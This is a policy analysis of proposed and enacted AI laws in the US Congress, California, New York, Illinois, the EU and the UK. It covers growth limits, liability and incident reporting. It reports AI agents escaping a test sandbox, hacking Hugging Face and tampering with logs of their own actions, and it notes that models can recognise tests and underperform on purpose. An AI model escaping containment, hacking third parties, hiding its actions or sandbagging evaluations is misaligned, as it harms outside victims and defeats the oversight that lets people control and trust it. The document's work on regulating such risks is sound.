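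Hashim and colleagues call this the first bill to tackle recursive self-improvement directly. CAISI could require companies to set and keep within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. It could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That seems right, but the wording leaves open who would choose the limits. If companies choose their own, CAISI also needs the power to reject limits that are too high to have any effect.

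"Meaningful" will also be hard to define. A researcher who approves 480 AI-designed experiments in an eight-hour day spends only a minute on each. CAISI could cap the number of approvals per person, or check whether reviewers catch errors that evaluators have planted. The second method is better because it tests whether the person understands the work.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, this rule should cover a victim like Hugging Face even when nobody has sold the AI. If the final text doesn't require proof of carelessness, the rule would be a form of strict liability, but only when the AI did something nobody intended. A developer would not have to pay when a customer deliberately used its model to commit fraud.

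The draft's worst feature is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. CAISI would need time to write standards and hire people, but it could place a few evaluators in each company before the standards are finished, so Congress could bring that part forward by a year.

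### Whether anyone could measure a growth limit

A speed limit on AI progress would be harder to enforce than one on a road because AI capability has no agreed unit like the mile. A regulator could use test scores, but a test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. It could instead measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of skilled human work. If CAISI allowed this figure to double once a year, and a company's best model could handle 20-hour tasks, the company's next model would have to stay below 40 hours.

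Suppose the company finishes training that model after eight months and finds that it can handle 60-hour tasks. The company has broken the limit unintentionally, because nobody can predict exactly what a training run will produce. Destroying the model would waste a great deal of money, so a more sensible remedy is to forbid the company to use it until the limit catches up. If the limit doubles steadily, it would rise from 20 hours to 60 about 19 months after the starting date, since tripling takes about 1.6 doublings. The company would therefore have to wait about 11 months.

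A rule like this would slow self-improvement without preventing the training, because a model that nobody runs can't do research. It also fits well with the rest of the SAFE AI Act, under which evaluators would test models before internal deployment. Evaluators could then identify a 60-hour model before its developer used it to speed up work on the next one.

Cheating would be the harder problem, because both the company and the model might try to get a misleadingly low score. Coxon told Axios that it had become routine for models to recognize when they are being tested, and a model that recognized a test could deliberately do badly. A company could also make an old, approved model more capable by giving it better tools, without training anything new. Evaluators would therefore have to test the whole system as the company uses it, and repeat the tests every few months.

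A limit on inputs avoids some of this, because inspectors can count chips and check electricity use without relying on tests on which a model could deliberately underperform. But a fixed limit on computing power restricts companies less as methods improve. If researchers learned to do twice as much with each chip every year, a company could do eight times as much after three years with the same number of chips. CAISI would have to keep lowering the limit, and the companies would fight each reduction. They could also disguise research as work for customers, as they could under Kokotajlo's proposed cap.

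None of these measures is good enough on its own, but together they might catch a large acceleration. A company would have trouble explaining simultaneous jumps in its chip use, test results and internal research figures. A regulator trying to distinguish 90% growth from 110% would lose most of its cases in court, but it might win them if it acted only when models improved four times faster than the limit allowed. The first limits should therefore probably be loose, although loose limits would gain less time.

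### Whether a limit would survive competition with China

According to KSL, a common refrain in Washington is that any regulation of AI amounts to capitulation to China. This is a poor argument against reporting rules, and China has some AI rules itself. The argument is stronger against a growth limit, which is designed to slow American companies and doesn't apply to Chinese ones.

How long the United States could keep a limit without falling behind China depends on its lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a limit cuts their pace in half, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Americans lose half a month of their lead each month, and the lead is gone in a year. A two-month lead would last four months. A lead that short is possible, since a witness told a House subcommittee in June that models anyone can download were only a couple of months behind the best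 ones. A strict American limit that lasted for years would probably put Chinese companies ahead, and Congress would likely repeal it well before then.

A limit could last longer if the United States also slowed China down. Speaker Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to replace him in January, have supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or renting it remote access to them. Members who support these controls mostly want to win the AI race, but the controls would also give American regulators more time. Chinese companies might respond by making better use of weaker chips, so Congress shouldn't count on gaining a fixed number of months.

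The other is an international agreement. The July letter asked for an international effort, and on September 23 Senators Ben Ray Luján and Chris Van Hollen urged Trump to negotiate with China on standards for developing, testing and using frontier models. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban on superintelligence official US policy. China's government has its own reasons to fear AI it can't control, but each side would want proof that the other was complying. Satellites can spot large data centers but can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or designing a new model.

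One advantage of the SAFE AI Act's limit is that CAISI could change it. CAISI could set a loose limit at first, tighten it if China agreed to a limit, and relax it if a Chinese company caught up. But an administration that cared mostly about winning could also have the limit set too high to matter. A limit fixed in the statute would be harder to weaken quietly, but Congress would be much less likely to pass it.

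### Which committee would do the work

The SAFE AI Act covers safety testing, liability and national security, which belong to different committees, and each committee's chair can delay a bill. Ruben Gallego, the Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders on September 9 to create a bipartisan select committee on AI in the next Congress. Luján made a similar request two weeks later. He argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that informal working groups can't build expertise or carry out sustained oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He wanted the committee to examine AI researchers' warnings seriously without assuming that every prediction would come true.

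*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls for a joint committee to deal specifically with automated AI research. A joint committee could save time, since the House and Senate would hear the same evidence and might write similar bills. But Luján's version would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. If it could only hold hearings and make recommendations, any bill it favored would still have to get past the chairs of those committees. Congress's earlier working groups on AI produced little beyond road maps and basic proposals.

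Committee chairs are the main obstacle to a new panel. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee in the House, but Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Van Hollen, who backed a joint committee, lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea.

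House members from both parties already have a less formal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they launched in November with Beyer, Moran and Whitesides as chairs. Each chair has sponsored one of the bills on self-improvement or shutdown, and more than two dozen members have joined. The caucus plans to help write legislation and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but it has no subpoena power and can't send a bill to the floor. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, so the incoming committee chairs will have reason to want AI bills of their own. Trump, who could veto those bills, still objects to measures that might hold the industry back.

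## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debated, three states enacted laws on frontier AI: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and none gives victims a new right to sue.

The states passed their laws in response to warnings. Even the Illinois law, the latest of the three, passed the legislature in May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law's sponsor wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

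Passing a law is easier in these states than in Congress, because a simple majority in each chamber can send a bill to the governor. State politicians also blamed Congress for doing nothing. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said at the signing that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Daily Herald. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's law, as saying it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing as well.

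### The bill California's governor vetoed

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. He introduced it in February 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or enabling mass deaths or enormous damage, for example through an attack on the power grid. They would also have needed a way to shut the models down and a yearly outside audit. According to Brookings, companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities and intended uses.

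The state attorney general could have sued over damage and over threats to public safety. Unlike a victim suing for negligence, the state could therefore have gone to court before anyone was hurt.

Opponents mostly argued that the danger was imaginary. In an unusual step, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about a state bill, calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Some technology executives called the concerns science fiction. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill. The bill passed both chambers, but Newsom vetoed it in late September 2024.

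Newsom gave a different reason in his veto message. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a bill covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Small specialized models can be dangerous, but a year later Newsom signed a law that also covers only the largest models, so this objection can't have been decisive. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports that he had also found SB 1047 too stringent, which better explains why he signed the later law.

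### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state focus on transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to match. It passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 45 to 7, Fisher Phillips reports.

SB 53 kept incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty of care. The words "due care" appear in *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) only in the opening findings, which impose no obligations. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying.

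The central duty is to publish a safety plan and follow it. A large developer that breaks its own plan, or makes a misleading statement about following it, can owe up to $1 million per violation. This is progress, because before SB 53 a company could abandon a safety promise without breaking any law written for AI. But the company still writes the plan, and if the plan says it will isolate test agents from the internet "where appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation.

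SB 53 also lets a company weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. The law wouldn't prevent this, but a company would have to justify the change publicly if the promise was in its plan.

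The whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who noticed an escaped agent would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach of California's SB 53 on the grounds that AI changes quickly, so acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies choose their safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better laws later. This is sensible when nobody is sure what good practice looks like, but it works only if the evidence reaches the state.

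### The three laws compared

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a tougher bill than California's. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP reports that it also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed both provisions. Much of the final text came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois also based SB 315 on California's law but added audits.

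| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
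| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No |

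A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and the biggest developers bring in far more. The penalties are therefore too small to deter a company that expects to profit from breaking its plan, though bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

The Illinois audits could make the safety plans more credible. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own plan, so a company could pass every year with a poor plan that it followed.

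The three states' laws are similar enough to weaken the argument that state rules create an unmanageable patchwork. Latham & Watkins, which advises developers, expects compliance programs built for California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois.

SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue under ordinary law. Hugging Face, for example, could sue OpenAI for negligence in California. A published safety plan might help the plaintiff, because a jury could see the company's failure to follow it as evidence of carelessness.

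### Internal use and automated research

All three laws cover models that a company uses only internally, where self-improving AI would first appear. In California, a large developer must describe in its plan how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that it sets.

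SB 53 doesn't mention AI that does AI research, and the other two laws largely copy its provisions on internal use. A company could hand 90% of its research to AI without telling California, unless the company itself judged this to be a catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges California has yet to address. The legislature could start by requiring companies' quarterly summaries to state how much research AI does without human review.

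### What developers have told California

Almost nobody outside the state government knows what companies have filed under SB 53. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has set up a confidential channel for reports, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts those reports from public records requests. The office's first annual summary, which will contain only anonymized and combined details, isn't due until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

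In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, arguing that OpenAI had violated its own safety plan, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies, according to Fortune (2026). The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

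Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law also did not require reports of the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, so the public learned of all of them from the companies' own announcements.

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside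 a test designed to provoke such deception. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's definition includes the same wording on deception.

The breach arguably fell into this last category, because the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so the exclusion appears not to apply, although KQED says it does. The bigger obstacle is showing that the agents' deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, but a company in OpenAI's position could reasonably have filed a report to be safe.

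Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the breach raised this risk. The bill would also have required yearly audits starting in 2026, but an audit before May would not have found the message board.

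Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom asked for harmonized rules without naming SB 53, although some coverage treated the new proposal as a complete reversal. Monitoring would help, but the state also needs to know the results. The simplest fix would be to require developers to report any unauthorized entry by their agents into someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt.

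### Falling back on older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued the company on November 16. His main claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition law, both much older than SB 53. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

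According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. If the figures are right, the investigation revealed far more incidents than voluntary disclosure had. The complaint also describes an escape on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI's systems allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before a person intervened.

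Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. A court could find more violations, but an order changing how OpenAI tests models is a bigger threat to the company than the penalties.

Newsom has returned to parts of the bill he vetoed. In September he signed one law that sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and another that creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He also signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

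### The Illinois liability shield

While Illinois was working on its safety law, another bill there would have protected developers from lawsuits over large disasters. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, if it had published certain safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

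Under this bill, a careless developer could owe the full amount if its agent did $900 million in damage, but would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. The threat of lawsuits is already weakest for disasters that would bankrupt a company, and the bill would remove it even when the company could easily pay. Supporters could point to the safety disclosures the state would get in return, but California had already obtained similar ones without giving up anyone's right to sue.

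OpenAI backed the bill, but Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). People rarely favor exempting companies from anything, so the poll is weak evidence of how residents view granting immunity in exchange for disclosure.

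In April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) still listed a February 18 committee referral as the bill's last action. A month later, the legislature passed SB 315 instead.

### How typical these states are

Most state policymakers have worried about other risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for official AI committees in all 50 states and found them in 31, of which 18 had published reports. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from 65 documents on AI risk.

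The share of state reports that mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm is 13% in the study's text but 16% in its table. The table's figure must be closer, because two of the 18 reports would be 11% and three would be almost 17%. In the catalogue, 57% of documents mentioned these risks. None of the state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appeared in 48% of the catalogue's documents. Half of the state reports raised the more familiar problem of AI that works less well for some groups of people.

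The comparison exaggerates the gap. The catalogue's documents were selected because they classify AI risks, so they mention more risks, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the committees were asked mainly to look at jobs or the government's own use of AI. The sample also includes California's 2023 report on generative AI but not the 2025 expert report that shaped SB 53, and it has nothing from New York. Still, the comparison suggests that the three frontier laws owed more to a few determined sponsors than to widespread alarm in state governments.

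State action may be spreading beyond California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The committee reports all predate the Hugging Face breach. Since the breach, Iowa's attorney general has led a coalition of 15 states, including Texas, Alabama and Utah, in demanding information from OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

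## The European Union and other parliaments

The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the time of the attack, the EU had rules for the most capable models and was about to gain the power to fine companies that broke them. But its plan to help victims sue AI companies had failed, so a European business attacked by a runaway agent would mostly have to rely on national law.

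Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) can call for a new law but can't introduce one. Many EU laws are directives, which each member state has to write into its own law.

### The liability plan that failed

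In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. The proposal applied to claims outside a contract, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* shows that it covered only those based on fault, the European counterpart of negligence.

The proposal would have helped victims in two ways, one of which was a presumption of causation. Suppose a company ignores the instructions for its delivery drones and one crashes through a greenhouse. The greenhouse's owner has to connect the company's lapse to the drone's behavior, and the drone's behavior to the broken glass. The first link is very hard to prove when nobody can explain why the software steered as it did. If the owner showed that the company was at fault and that the lapse had probably affected the steering,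 the court would presume the first link unless the company disproved it. The owner would still have to prove the second link, as the European Parliament's *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* notes.

The other was access to evidence. EU Law Analysis (2023) explains that a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the company had refused, the court would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care, unless the company could show otherwise.

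*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025. The Commission was cutting rules at the time to make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told MEPs that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. Both explanations are plausible, since a stalled proposal is easy to drop when the Commission is looking for rules to cut.

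MEPs returned to the subject on October 22, 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it junk and make the manufacturer pay. She wanted a new liability law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But Kokalari had helped lead Parliament's work on amendments that delayed part of the Act. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, has also pointed out that fines under the Act don't go to victims.

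### Software as a product

Síkela also argued that another law already addresses some of these issues. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's 1985 product liability rules and expressly counts software as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. A chatbot that went on sale in November 2026 would still fall under the old rules.

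A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, so the other directive's idea of access to evidence partly survived even though that directive failed.

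Courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that these are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

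The directive handles changing software better than the AI LEAD Act in the US Congress, which focuses on the moment of sale. A European court can consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a company that still controls its software through updates can't escape liability by saying the defect arose after the sale. The three-year deadline for suing doesn't start until the victim knows, or should know, which company is responsible, which matters when an anonymous agent caused the harm.

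A company is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company that simply didn't look for the defect is not protected, because the test is what science could have found. This defense could prove important for AI, because the science of testing AI is immature and some developers might succeed with it. Member states may remove the defense for particular kinds of product if they can show that this serves the public interest.

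The directive's biggest limits are that only people, not companies, can claim, and only for certain losses. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed data, along with the financial losses that follow from these. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and financial loss on its own. A family can therefore claim if an AI agent wipes its photographs, but a shop can't claim for its customer records.

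### Whether a European company could recover its loss

Suppose the freight firm from the earlier example is in Rotterdam. Under the new directive, the firm and its self-employed customers would probably recover none of their $2.5 million in losses. The firm is a company, and its server and data were for professional use. The customers are people, but they lost business deliveries.

This is true even if a retailer had bought the agent and was using it to compare prices. A developer that was still testing the agent, as OpenAI was, would also have the defense that it never placed the product on the European market or put it into service there. A developer that ran its tests in Europe might lose this defense, because the directive counts some first uses of a product as putting it into service and treats a company that builds software for its own use as a manufacturer.

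The firm could still sue for carelessness under Dutch law, because the directive does not change national rules on fault. It would be in much the same position as an American firm suing for negligence, except that it might have to collect the money in the United States.

The withdrawn directive would have helped less than its supporters suggest. Its rule on disclosing evidence applied only to high-risk systems, which the AI Act defines mainly by use, in areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent taking a hacking exam probably wouldn't qualify, so the firm couldn't have used the rule to get the test logs. The presumption of causation would have been more useful, but the firm would still have had to prove fault. Van Sparrentak's idea of covering testing and development suits this kind of breach better. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested something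 similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 would have regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for software that sorted job applications and almost none for software that recommended songs. IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended a similar approach to the US Senate two years later.

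ChatGPT made the plan look incomplete, because the same model could write poems, sort job applications and help with hacking. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models to its version of the Act. Negotiations with national governments began that month, and MEPs debated generative AI with the Commission in July, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*. France, Germany and Italy preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. That December, negotiators compromised on light duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose "systemic risk".

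Legislators added these duties after a popular product exposed a gap in a bill they were already considering, not in response to a disaster. Adding a chapter to that bill was much easier than starting a new one, as Congress would have had to do in 2023.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws. The Commission can change this figure.

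Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks of large-scale harm, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These risks include chemical and biological attacks, hacking, and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to make a company restrict a model in the European market, withdraw it or recall it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

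A company with inadequate safeguards can owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with €40 billion in sales could owe up to €1.2 billion, far more than the penalties in the three state laws.

### Applying the Act to agents that escape

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their first incidents before announcing them, officials said at the end of July. California, by contrast, received no report of the Hugging Face breach under its own law. But in November, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen admitted that her officials had learned of some other cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she had just sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents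 there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A reporting duty can't fix that unless companies must also monitor their agents.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company is only testing. OpenAI says it never put the main model behind the breach on the market, and the Act has exemptions for research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

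If courts accept this reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little power over the test beforehand. The threat of punishment could still encourage caution, because developers can't know in advance which tests will go wrong. The companies can reasonably object that a law on products shouldn't start to apply because of a laboratory accident. A court may soon have to decide. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, possibly on the theory that they failed to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

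The Commission has also asked its scientific advisers about self-improving AI. On October 9, the AI Act's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and recursive self-improvement, according to the Commission. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, who had testified to the US Senate nine days earlier, and Hjalmar Wijk, who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

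### What MEPs said about advanced AI

In the spring, MEPs mostly treated powerful AI as a matter of foreign dependence. On May 19 they debated Anthropic's Mythos, and the main political groups wanted Europe to invest in its own models, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. The speakers quoted in tportal's *Europarlamentarci upozorili* worried that criminals and hostile governments would use such models. Four weeks later, Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to McGinley's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The vote left the duties on the most capable models in place.

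By autumn, the debate had turned to loss of control. In her annual address to Parliament on September 16, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited the Hugging Face incident and said that the heads of the leading AI companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on self-improving models. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) observes that the steps she announced were partnerships and a meeting. She proposed no limits on the companies, but offered to support their own efforts to slow down. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, later objected that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Dario Amodei's September essay.

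At the October debate, MEPs from rival parties found it easier to agree on international rules than on European ones. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release, incident reports and liability. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed an "AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. That autumn, Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution that calls for an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation treaties. But Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* shows that the resolution was mostly about AI in elections and public administration, so many members may have voted for it with those subjects in mind.

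### Superintelligence at Westminster

British parliamentarians discussed superintelligence earlier and more directly. MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, in a format that doesn't allow votes, according to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The House of Lords then discussed advanced AI four times in four weeks.

On January 8, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep AI controllable. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had prompted the question by warning of possible future risks from AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control" (House of Lords Library). On January 29, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Foster saw the second such debate in a month as a sign of growing concern. She and Hunt both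 thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support, so the debates may partly reflect how well that group is organized.

Ministers engaged with the subject. Baroness Lloyd told peers on January 26 that Britain's AI Security Institute focused partly on tracking AI abilities that would test the limits of human control, according to Parallel Parliament. On February 3, Lord Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. In June, another minister said the institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But early access depends on the companies' cooperation, and a ban on superintelligence would need much more than a good testing body.

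After the breach, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in a letter dated September 4 what reporting rules existed and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her questions suggest that Britain was behind the EU, where legislators settled both points in principle in 2023. Three days later, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to the AI Security Institute that it had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and jobs, but members also need to be able to question the institute if ministers rely on it to reassure Parliament.

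### How much parliaments talk about AI

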